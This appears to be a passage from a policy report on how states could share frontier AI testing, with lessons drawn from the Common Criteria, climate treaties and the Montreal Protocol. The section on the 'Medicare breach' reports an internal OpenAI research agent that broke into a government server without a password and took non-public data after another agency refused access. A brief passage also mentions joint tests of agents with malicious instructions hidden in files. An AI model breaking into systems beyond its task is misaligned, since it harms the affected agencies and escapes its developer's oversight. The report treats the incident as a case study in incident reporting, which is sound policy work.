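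The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that the institute would be able to test the latest models. NDTV Profit treats this as a reversal of American policy, while The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan was cautious about how long the access would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

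Singapore has a capable testing institute but less access than Britain, so skill alone is evidently not enough to secure the same access. Its government signed an agreement with Anthropic in October that covers technical exchanges on evaluation, testing standards and incident response, but The Straits Times reports that the agreement gives Singapore no priority access to unreleased models. Britain's larger budget, earlier start and relationship with Washington could all explain the difference, and two countries are too few to separate these causes.

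A coalition could apply this lesson by setting a term that forbids home states to block qualified testers from other members. Otherwise the United States could meet a requirement to test every model, and the other members would still have to trust its results.

### Joint tests across the network

Testing bodies can also divide an evaluation between them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has run several joint exercises. One, published in February 2025, examined how well models followed safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) records that Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, with participants from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea.

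The third exercise, whose results came out that July, tested agents, which plan and use tools as well as answer questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the same nine participants, which do not include the United States. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's led the part on cybersecurity. The European AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

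For the first part, the organisers assembled 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. Most came from public collections. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, together with the simulated tools that the agents would use. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, while others were innocent requests that contained a trap, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a file or a password among the messages that the agent had to post.

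Participants translated the tasks into eight languages, from French and Japanese to Telugu and Kiswahili. Singapore then ran them on two models, one with closed weights and one with open weights. Two further models judged each agent's whole sequence of actions, and human annotators checked the verdicts. The organisers calculated two figures:

- pass rate = tasks that humans marked as passed ÷ all tasks;
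- discrepancy rate = tasks on which a human and the judging model disagreed ÷ all tasks that humans could mark.

The second figure matters to any state that hopes to save money by using models to grade tests. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* reports that automated and human evaluations in the earlier exercise were sometimes inconsistent, partly because people disagreed about a task and its context. The exercise also showed that agents could mishandle sensitive data during ordinary, harmless requests. Singapore and South Korea then ran a joint test with more realistic tasks.

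Seah and colleagues say they mainly wanted to improve testing methods, so the scores matter less than how the institutes shared the work. Kenya contributed local knowledge without having to run the models, and France and South Korea tried their own variations. All of this could be done with an ordinary customer's access. A coalition can't infer from the fraud and leakage tests whether the same group could test an unreleased model for help with biological weapons. Fewer people have the expertise for that work, and members would have good reason to limit who sees the results.

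### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures about Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that the agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of the company's public products. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server run commands without a password.

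Almost 100 pages of government emails and messages, which a minister later gave to parliament, show how slowly the news travelled:

- 18 June, US time: the agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
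- 11 September: the agency's staff find the email in a daily check.
- 15 September: they confirm the weakness, inform the Australian Signals Directorate, a national intelligence agency, and take the portal offline.
- 19 September: the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion in New York four days later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its model accessed patients' records.

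Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI sent the email 84 days after the breach. OpenAI had documented what happened at least 29 days before sending it. According to CSIS, the EU's Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Services Australia rated this breach as low in impact, so it might not have counted as serious. This suggests that a coalition should also require reports of minor incidents when they involve a model acting outside its instructions.

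Australia could not have shortened OpenAI's part of the delay by testing released models, because the model involved was in internal use. OpenAI had the agent's logs, and only the US government could have ordered it to monitor them or report what it found. No affected state could have repeated the review that uncovered the breach from outside the company. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that the review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI picking out material for humans to examine.

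The other nine days were Australia's own responsibility. Nobody contacted its testing institute until after the agency had confirmed the weakness and shut the portal. A staffed contact point for AI incidents would have helped more than better evaluators. Any state could set one up, even a state with no developer or data centres.

Australia had some informal influence over OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before a parliamentary inquiry, but the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. He said OpenAI had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI also has a reason to repair relations, because it is involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney, according to The Straits Times'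 *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. A smaller country where OpenAI had no plans to invest might have received less attention.

The Australian government now wants legal powers as well. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to disclose immediately when their models go rogue, and will have to open the models to evaluation. But the review, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". If a developer had few staff or assets in Australia, even a firm law would face the problem that Hacker and colleagues describe.

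Singapore has asked the major developers to share details of incidents immediately. Lehane promised that OpenAI would alert those affected as soon as it was confident that something had happened, but he did not commit to a deadline. A coalition could require developers' home states to make them notify the affected government within a fixed time, and require every member to keep a contact point able to act on the notice.

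### Accepting another state's certificate

Governments already share the work of testing ordinary security products, such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems, under an international standard called the Common Criteria. A manufacturer pays an approved laboratory to examine its product against stated security requirements. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate if the product passes.

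Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about thirty states accept one another's certificates, so manufacturers don't have to repeat the same evaluation in every country. The arrangement has two classes of member. Certificate-authorizing members run certification bodies and issue certificates that the others recognise, while certificate-consuming members only accept them. A state that wants to issue certificates must let experts from existing issuers observe how its certification body works, and the members check one another from time to time.

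Each state chooses its role, which has little to do with its wealth or where manufacturers are based. Ethiopia is a consuming member, and so is the UK, which stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Singapore became an issuer the same year. In an AI version, the UK could issue certificates for American models, Kenya could accept them, and either could change its role later. Accepting certificates would also give Paris signatories such as Sierra Leone a practical way to recognize another country's standards.

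The arrangement works partly because some governments will buy only certified products, so manufacturers who want certificates give the laboratory the designs and documents it needs. AI developers might do the same if coalition members bought or admitted only certified models. But an American company could not give a model to a British laboratory if the US government forbade it, and the Common Criteria have no way to deal with a home state that blocks a test. The events of September 2026 make such a ban a realistic worry.

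AI certificates would also be harder to rely on. A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in a specified configuration, and the laboratory checks for security features that the manufacturer has described. A frontier model can gain new abilities when someone connects it to new tools or fine-tunes it, and evaluators often look for abilities that nobody intended. Failing to find one is weaker evidence than confirming that a firewall's access controls work. Since the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, a coalition would have to stop developers from choosing lenient testers.

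Since 2014, members of the Common Criteria arrangement have generally recognised one another's results automatically only up to the second of seven levels of assurance, or up to the fourth for products that meet requirements the members have developed together. States can still insist on their own checks where national security is at stake. For frontier AI, deployer states would most need to accept foreign results on the riskiest models, since few of those states could repeat the tests.

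Joint requirements might increase trust, as they do for security products, and the network's exercises are an early step towards them. Members that accept certificates would also need to know why a model passed, to be told promptly of later incidents and to have the right to suspend recognition. Even then, certification would cover only models that a developer submits, so it would leave out those still in internal use.

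## What happened when climate law divided states into groups?

Members of the Common Criteria arrangement choose whether to issue certificates or only accept them. States had less choice under the UN climate convention of 1992, which listed the countries that had to act first. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets only for those countries. The United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified the protocol, largely because China and India had no targets. In 2015 governments stopped using the list to assign targets and let every state set its own.

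A coalition that gave home states heavier testing duties than deployer states would divide its members in a similar way, and the home states might object for similar reasons.

### The principle behind the lists

Lawyers call the principle common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), meaning that all states share a duty but owe different efforts. Its best-known wording is Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding text that governments adopted at a UN conference in June 1992. Principle 7 bases the differences on states' "different contributions to global environmental degradation". In it, developed countries also acknowledge a particular responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command. Principle 7 therefore includes both grounds that Rajamani described, contribution to the problem and capacity to act.

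In 1992 the two grounds applied to roughly the same countries, so negotiators could leave open which mattered more. The US government did not want contribution to imply guilt. In a written statement on Principle 7, it accepted that developed countries had a special leadership role because of their wealth and expertise, but rejected any reading that created liabilities for the United States or reduced developing countries' responsibilities. A future American government could take the same position on AI, agreeing to lead on testing because it has authority over the developers but refusing to admit that those developers had made other countries less safe.

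Unequal terms can also leave every party better off than uniform ones would, as the American legal scholar Christopher Stone argued in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities in International Law* (2004). Other unequal terms shift the gains towards poorer states, and can do so to the point that the overall result is worse.

On that view, having the United States test unreleased American models leaves everyone better off, because no other state can order the tests. Paying to train Kenyan testers would shift some of the gains to Kenya. Excusing a poor country's frontier developer from testing would be much harder to defend, since an accident could harm every other member.

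### The convention's annexes

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change gives every party some duties, such as compiling an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions. Two annexes then name the states that owe more:

- Annex I lists the countries that belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, in 1992, together with Russia, Ukraine and other former communist states in Europe. They had to adopt policies with the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels.
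- Annex II lists only the OECD members. They also had to pay for developing countries' reports and help with the cost of cutting emissions.

Deadlines also differed. Annex I countries had six months to submit their first report, most others had three years, and the least developed countries could report when they chose. Under the convention, how far developing countries carry out their commitments will also depend on whether developed countries deliver the promised money and technology. An AI coalition that wrote a similar clause would give deployer states a reason to wait if the help didn't arrive.

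The convention never defined "developed country", and in practice OECD membership in 1992 decided most states' group. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, but neither moved into Annex I, because a state had to consent to being added. Malta and Cyprus asked to be added after they entered the EU. Turkey asked for lighter terms, and in 2001 the parties agreed to remove it from Annex II. States with heavier duties therefore had a reason to seek release from them, and few other states had a reason to accept them.

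### Kyoto and the Senate

In Berlin in 1995, the parties agreed to negotiate new targets for Annex I countries and no new commitments for anyone else. The US Senate objected before the talks were over, voting 95–0 on 25 July 1997 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska.

The Byrd–Hagel resolution opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would set new limits for Annex I countries without also setting specific commitments for developing countries within the same period. It did not require identical cuts, so a smaller target for China might have met the requirement for developing countries, but a promise to discuss Chinese targets after 2012 would not have. The resolution had no legal force, but no senator had voted against it, and ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of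 the Senate.

Negotiators completed the Kyoto Protocol that December without any targets for developing countries. Annex I countries were to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. They bargained over their individual targets, which varied widely. The United States accepted a 7 per cent cut, while Australia won an 8 per cent increase. EU members pooled their 8 per cent cut and divided it among themselves, with Germany promising to emit 21 per cent less and Portugal allowed to emit 27 per cent more. Home states in an AI coalition could likewise commit to different amounts of testing, or divide a common programme among themselves.

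President Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, citing the exemption for China and India and the cost to the American economy.

The American refusal nearly stopped the protocol for everyone. It could take effect only after Annex I countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent, so the others could not reach the threshold without Russia, which ratified in late 2004. If a testing agreement set a similar threshold for frontier training compute, the United States could be able to block it alone.

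Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in the protocol's first period complied, although nine had to use its trading mechanisms. The countries succeeded partly because industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed, which cut emissions before anyone agreed a target. Canada withdrew, and world emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels were about 50% higher in 2012 than in 1990.

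### A list that aged

The countries in Annex I produced most of the world's emissions when negotiators drew up the list. Their share has since halved. The figures below are approximate and cover carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement, using data from the Global Carbon Project, a research network.

| Share of world emissions | 1990 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I countries | 66% | 32% |
| of which the United States | 22% | 13% |
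| Countries outside Annex I | 31% | 65% |
| of which China | 11% | 32% |
| International shipping and aviation | 3% | 3% |

China now emits about as much as all the Annex I countries combined. A treaty that set targets only for Annex I countries would leave about two-thirds of emissions without a limit.

There was still a case for heavier duties on the old industrial countries, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. The United States has produced about 24 per cent of all fossil carbon dioxide since 1850 and China about 15 per cent. Negotiators could therefore name a different leading contributor depending on whether they counted one year's emissions or the total since 1850. The annexes included no method for settling that argument or updating the answer.

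### The Paris Agreement

The two largest emitters, the United States and China, did much to shape the solution. In November 2014, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced their national climate goals and added a reference to different national circumstances to the usual wording on "common but differentiated responsibilities" (CBDR). Negotiators put the same idea into the Paris Agreement in December 2015.

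Every party to the agreement has to follow the same procedure:

1. Prepare a national target and publish it.
2. Take domestic measures with the aim of achieving it.
3. Report emissions and progress, which outside experts review.
4. Submit a new target every five years that goes further than the last.

States must follow the procedure but have no legal duty to reach the target. The agreement says only that developed countries "should" take the lead with cuts across their whole economies. The last draft said "shall", but American negotiators insisted on "should" because a binding duty to cut emissions might have needed the Senate's consent. Obama was then able to join without a Senate vote.

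Rajamani's *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement* (2016) explains how the agreement distinguishes between states differently on each subject. On emissions, each state in effect chooses its own level of effort. On finance, the agreement keeps the old division, requiring developed countries to provide money and letting others do so voluntarily. On reporting, it gives flexibility to developing countries that need it because of limited capacity.

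The parties applied that flexibility in the reporting rules they agreed in 2018. A party normally reports seven greenhouse gases, but a developing country that lacks the capacity may report as few as three. It has to state publicly which rule it is relaxing, explain what prevents full compliance and estimate when its reporting will improve. Expert reviewers can't challenge its decision to use the flexibility, so the country decides for itself whether it needs lighter terms.

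Almost every state joined the Paris Agreement, including the United States, China and India, which Kyoto had never bound together. The tradeoff was weaker control over what each state promised. Most parties missed the February 2025 deadline for new targets. That November, the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5 °C this century even if states met every target, whereas the agreement aims for well below 2 °C.

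### What the principle now means in law

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. Such opinions are not binding, but governments and other courts give them considerable weight. The court treated CBDR as a guide to interpreting the climate treaties. *Allocating Climate Burdens Fairly* (2025), a newspaper column about the opinion, emphasises the historical argument that identical duties would be unfair to developing countries because developed states' industry caused most of the problem.

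The court also read the phrase about national circumstances to mean that a country's status as developed or developing can change. That reading makes it harder for a country that has grown rich since 1992 to rely on a list from that year.

The court also limited states' freedom to choose their targets. A state must take proper care in setting its target, which must represent its highest possible ambition. The care required depends partly on the state's past emissions and level of development. Separately from the treaties, all states have a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the environment, and that duty becomes more demanding as a state's capacity grows.

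Customary law matters here because the United States is leaving the treaties. Its second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026. That month, President Donald Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention, effective one year after formal notice. On the court's reasoning, the United States would still have a duty to prevent serious climate harm, though it would be hard to enforce.

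Customary law might one day apply to AI as well. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, warn against underestimating its role for advanced AI and mention the principle that states should not cause harm across borders. If a court applied that principle to AI, a home state that ignored an obviously dangerous model could be in breach even if it had joined no coalition. The climate opinion does not go that far, and a coalition could not rely on it to get models tested.

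### Proposals to apply the principle to AI

Several authors want to apply CBDR to AI governance, but for different purposes. The proposal closest to a testing condition is in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work on it.

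The report objects that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens but have little influence over the rules. It cites a count in which 118 of the 193 UN members had taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. It proposes sharing responsibilities according to each country's level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation", and cites the climate convention's CBDR principle as a precedent. Under this proposal, the leading developers would assess the risks of frontier models, and the parties affected by those models would keep a right to supervise.

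This would put the testing where the models are and give deployer states a say in it. But the three criteria can conflict, as role and wealth do for China, and the report has no rule for weighing them. The report also warns that a regulatory gap in any single country could become a global risk, which limits how light any state's terms can safely be.

Ullah and Sohail (2025), in *Regulating AI Across Borders*, propose a binding treaty modelled partly on the Paris Agreement. States' commitments would scale with their capacity and technological level, so that developed and developing countries could join without having to meet the same demands. General obligations would still apply to every state, and annexes would cover sensitive uses such as biometric surveillance.

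Ullah and Sohail would require companies that develop general-purpose AI to assess risks before deployment, undergo audits afterwards and keep disclosing their systems' effects. They do not say whether a state with little capacity could relax these requirements for a developer on its territory. If it could, the treaty would encourage developers to move to weaker jurisdictions, which Ullah and Sohail want to prevent. A coalition that borrowed their plan would need to hold developers to the same requirements everywhere and vary only governments' duties according to their capacity.

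Civil society groups have used the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) mainly to ask for support. Third World Network, an advocacy organisation, reports that the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance want CBDR to inform cooperation on AI between developed and developing countries. The two groups argue that an unequal world economy holds back digital infrastructure and skills in developing countries, and they want global commitments to support locally led AI there. States have done little to define such duties, and *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) finds little progress in working out what the right to development requires of governments on AI.

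More computing power in Kenya might be fair and useful, but it would not by itself get any frontier model tested. A coalition that accepted the groups' argument about development would still have to decide who tests what.

### Does the climate model suit testing?

Frontier development, like past emissions, is concentrated in a few countries. However, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that borders cannot easily limit access to many models. Annex I had about 40 members, and the group of states with frontier developers would be much smaller. The principle that states contributing more to a problem should do more about it supports asking more of the United States and China than of Kenya.

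Contribution would have to mean something different for AI, though. Carbon dioxide from a factory that closed in 1950 still warms the planet, but the main danger from frontier AI comes from the newest models, so a country's past role matters less to what it should do now. If its only frontier developer fell behind, most of the reason for its heavier duties would disappear, apart from any open-weight models still in circulation. A coalition would need to look at who develops frontier models today, because a permanent list would become outdated even faster than Annex I did.

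A coalition could answer the Senate's 1997 objection more easily if it grouped states by whether they have frontier developers, because China would then be in the same group as the United States. Grouping them by income could revive the objection. But grouping by frontier developers would help only if China joined. If it stayed out, American senators could again say that a treaty restrained their companies and left the main competitor free.

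A more basic difference is how the harm arises. Warming depends on total emissions, so a large cut in Germany can make up for a small one in Portugal. But more thorough tests of Claude would not reduce the danger from an untested model made by another company. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, describes problems of this kind in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), using smallpox eradication as an example. Every country had to stop the disease, because it could spread again from the last place where it survived.

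But smallpox could survive in any country, whereas only a few have a frontier model to test. Exempting a state without a developer from running tests therefore leaves no model untested. Exempting a country that has one could leave a serious gap, even if the country is small and poor. One good test of a model can inform every member, so the coalition needs every model tested but doesn't need every state to run tests. This assumes that tests can find the dangers that matter. If they often miss those dangers, testing a model makes less difference.

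Self-chosen targets are therefore a poor fit for the testing itself. Under a Paris-style agreement, the United States could fulfil its pledge by encouraging voluntary tests, which it already does. Another home state could promise to test only for cyberattacks. Other members could criticise a weak pledge, but developers might release many new models before the next five-year round. A state can raise its climate target later and make up for some of the delay, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

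Villalobos and Maas raise a similar concern about starting with a vague treaty and adding details later. They note that the Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the climate convention and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it, while the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect within four months of its parent treaty. Because harm from AI could come sooner or be harder to repair than harm from climate change, they doubt that the world can safely start with broad, unspecific obligations.

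One proposal is a hybrid treaty, with detailed duties where states already agree and general duties elsewhere. It would also list further agreements that members must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. An AI coalition could make testing every frontier model before release one of the detailed duties, and settle harder questions, such as who pays for new institutes, in a later text.

The Paris reporting rules would suit the other tasks better. Suppose every member had to publish a yearly report on AI incidents. Sierra Leone could start with serious incidents in government systems, explain that it lacked the staff to cover private companies, and give a date by which it would cover them. Its partial report would be useful from the first year, and other members could check whether it met the date.

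## How did the Montreal Protocol bring developing countries under the same limits later?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Its main targets at first were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. Like the climate convention, the protocol required less of developing countries, but it set a date by which they had to make the same cuts as everyone else. Developed countries had to end their consumption of CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, and developing countries had until 2010.

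The protocol now has 198 parties, including every UN member. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves it, reports that the world has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The later deadlines were combined with payments to developing countries, limits on trade with countries outside the protocol and yearly reports, so it is hard to credit the phase-out to the deadlines alone.

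### The 0.3-kilogram test

An Article 5 party is a developing country entitled to later deadlines. The treaty text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* sets a numerical test as well: the country's yearly consumption of the first controlled substances had to be below 0.3 kg per person, either when it joined or at some time before 1999. The treaty weights each chemical by how much it damages ozone, and calculates consumption from trade and production figures:

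- consumption = production + imports − exports;
- consumption per person = consumption ÷ population.

A developing country of 50 million people would qualify if it consumed 12,000 tonnes a year, or 0.24 kg per person. At 18,000 tonnes, or 0.36 kg per person, it would have to meet the same deadlines as Germany or the United States. The dividing line for a country of this size is 15,000 tonnes.

During the delay, an Article 5 party still had to keep its consumption within 0.3 kg per person, so the country with 12,000 tonnes could add at most 3,000 more. When the cuts began, the treaty measured them from the country's average consumption in 1995–1997 or from 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower.

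Because the test is per person, a country with more people can consume more in total and still qualify. A developing country of a billion people could qualify while consuming 240,000 tonnes, although the country of 50 million failed with 18,000.

A 1993 note from the Ozone Secretariat named nine developing countries that were then outside Article 5, including South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The parties had listed two of the others, Bahrain and Malta, as contributors to the fund that helps poorer members. Both then submitted consumption data showing that they qualified for Article 5. Countries had a reason to produce such data, because the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/5* limited those without complete figures to two years of Article 5 status.

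The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XII/12* records Slovenia's request in 2000 to give up its developing-country status, and *Decision XVI/40* grants the same request from Malta in 2004. Both countries took on the full obligations. South Africa gained developing-country status in 1997, but according to the Ozone Secretariat, it promised in return not to go back to chemicals it had already phased out and not to ask for money to meet commitments that developed countries had made before that year.

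China remains an Article 5 party. The United States has proposed reclassifying it, but the other parties have not agreed.

### Later deadlines for the same cuts

At a 1990 meeting in London, the parties agreed to end CFC consumption by 2000, and Article 5 gave developing countries until 2010. In 1992 the developed countries moved their own deadline up to 1996. The deadline for developing countries stayed at 2010, so the gap grew from ten years to fourteen.

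Article 5 parties had to meet intermediate limits. They froze their CFC consumption in 1999, halved it by 2005 and cut it by 85 per cent by 2007. A government that fell behind would therefore miss a target years before the final date, while there was still time to help it.

The parties used a similar pattern for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced many CFCs and do less damage to ozone. Article 5 parties froze consumption in 2013 and have had to keep it below 32.5 per cent of their baseline since 2025. They must stop in 2030, although they may use small amounts until 2040, mainly to service old equipment. They are ahead of schedule so far, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). The agency, a campaign group, often criticises how governments carry out the protocol, so its favourable judgement here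 is more persuasive.

### Paying the extra cost

Parties at the London meeting also agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay Article 5 parties' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs of meeting the limits. If a refrigerator factory needs new equipment to use a safer chemical, the fund can pay for the equipment but not for the rest of the factory.

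The Multilateral Fund (2025) explained to the parties how it applies this idea to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the newest group of chemicals under the protocol. It can cover:

- new equipment, and the higher running costs of a converted factory for a limited period;
- patents, designs and the safe introduction of flammable substitutes;
- training for technicians and customs officers;
- lost profits and compensation for workers when a chemical plant closes.

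The fund also has rules against overpaying. Makers of household refrigerators can normally receive up to $13.76 for each kilogram of HFCs they stop using. For most Article 5 parties, factory capacity added after 1 January 2020 does not qualify for funding. Without that cutoff, a company could build a plant that used HFCs and then ask for money to convert it.

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the fund approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion from 1991 to 2025. The fund has supported projects in 144 countries and counts 510,094 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances phased out across production and consumption, weighted by the damage each does to ozone. These are the fund's own figures, and some factories would probably have converted anyway once substitutes became cheap.

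Most of the money went to the region that used most of the chemicals. By 2025, Asia and the Pacific had received about 61 per cent of approved funds and accounted for about 82 per cent of the phase-out. Based on the figures the fund gave the parties, the region received about $6,400 per tonne phased out, compared with almost $20,000 in Africa. The cost per tonne is higher for small consumers partly because each country needs its own officials, laws and customs training, however little it imports. AI testing could have similar fixed costs, which would favour funding one institute shared by several countries.

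The latest round of funding shows how promises of help can weaken. In November 2026 the parties agreed $695 million for 2027–2029, but only $360 million of this is new money and the rest is unspent. The Multilateral Fund lists $965 million for the previous three years. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that the protocol's expert panel had estimated the need for 2027–2029 at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, so the agreed sum covers 41 to 57 per cent of it.

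Donors can point out that the Multilateral Fund was not spending all its money. The fund's *2025* (2025) records approvals of $138 million for that year, well under a third of the three-year budget. The Environmental Investigation Agency blames a lack of ambition and calls the underspending a series of missed opportunities.

A shortage of money can also delay compliance. Under Article 5, developing countries' ability to carry out their duties will depend on finance and technology from developed countries. The climate convention has a similar clause, but Article 5 also lets a country that has taken all practicable steps notify the Secretariat that it cannot comply because the help was inadequate. The parties must then consider the case at their next meeting and can't use the non-compliance procedure against that country in the meantime.

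### Trade, reports and missed targets

States that stayed out of the protocol faced trade restrictions. Parties had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force in 1989, and they later stopped exports as well. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that wanted to keep buying CFCs, or selling refrigerators that used them, was therefore better off joining the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to the trade restrictions and the fund.

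These rules had an exception. Under the 1987 wording, reproduced in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), parties could still import from a non-party if a meeting of the parties found that the country fully complied with the controls and the country had submitted data to show this. A testing coalition could make the same exception for a country that tests its developers' models but can't join for political reasons.

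Every party reports its production, imports and exports of the controlled chemicals each year. A 1997 amendment also requires parties to license trade in them, which gives officials a record to compare with what other countries report. If Kenya reports fewer imports than its suppliers report exporting to it, the Secretariat has a discrepancy to investigate.

A committee of ten parties examines countries that miss their targets or fail to report. The country itself, the Secretariat or another party can raise a case. The committee usually asks for an explanation and a plan with new dates, and the full meeting of parties can offer help, issue a caution or suspend privileges such as trading rights. In 1995, for example, Russia said it would miss the 1996 deadline. The other parties accepted a later phase-out, which foreign donors helped pay for, and restricted Russia's exports in the meantime.

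Much of the committee's work is routine. The Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations* includes a 2025 request from Guinea to correct its baseline figures for HFCs, which the committee supported after Guinea supplied the evidence. The procedure works well when a government lacks staff or money and admits it, but is less useful when a government hides a breach or companies hide one from their government.

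### Four timetables for HFCs

HFCs replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce the production and use of HFCs.

By then, two groups of countries no longer seemed enough. Some developing countries had very hot climates and a fast-growing demand for air conditioning, and several former Soviet states wanted an easier start than other developed countries. The negotiators divided each of the original groups in two. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) gives the main dates:

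| Group | Examples | Limits begin | Final cut from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | United States, Germany, Japan | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Five former Soviet states | Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan | 2020 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most Article 5 parties | China, Brazil, Kenya | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| Ten other Article 5 parties | India, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

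India gets more time than China but has to make a slightly deeper final cut. The countries aren't grouped by income, since Kenya had to freeze its consumption four years before Saudi Arabia, which is richer. Climate and bargaining both influenced the grouping, and a coalition that let states negotiate their own testing groups should expect a similar result.

The amendment also calculates the baseline generously for Article 5 parties. China's baseline, for example, is its average HFC consumption in 2020–2022 plus 65 per cent of its HCFC baseline. Negotiators agreed the formula before those years, so a country could raise its later limit by using more HFCs during them. An AI coalition that based a state's duties on how much computing it had in some future year would give the state the same reason to build quickly before then.

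The Secretariat reports that almost all parties met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs fell in 2024. But an easier timetable did not persuade every country to join. allAfrica lists 22 parties that had not ratified the amendment by November 2026. They include five of the fifteen countries with specially adapted schedules: Iran, Iraq and Qatar from the group with the latest deadlines, and Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan from the former Soviet group. Among the other countries, about one in eleven had not ratified. The amendment's ban on trading HFCs with non-parties starts only in 2033, so these countries have lost little by waiting.

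### CFC-11 emissions after the deadline

The strongest test of enforcement came after the last extension for CFCs ended. From 2010, no country was supposed to produce CFC-11 for uses such as insulating foam, and reported production was close to zero. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but those emissions should have declined.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that, according to their monitoring stations, atmospheric CFC-11 was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They attributed the slowdown to a rise in emissions, which they estimated at about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, so the source was probably in the north.

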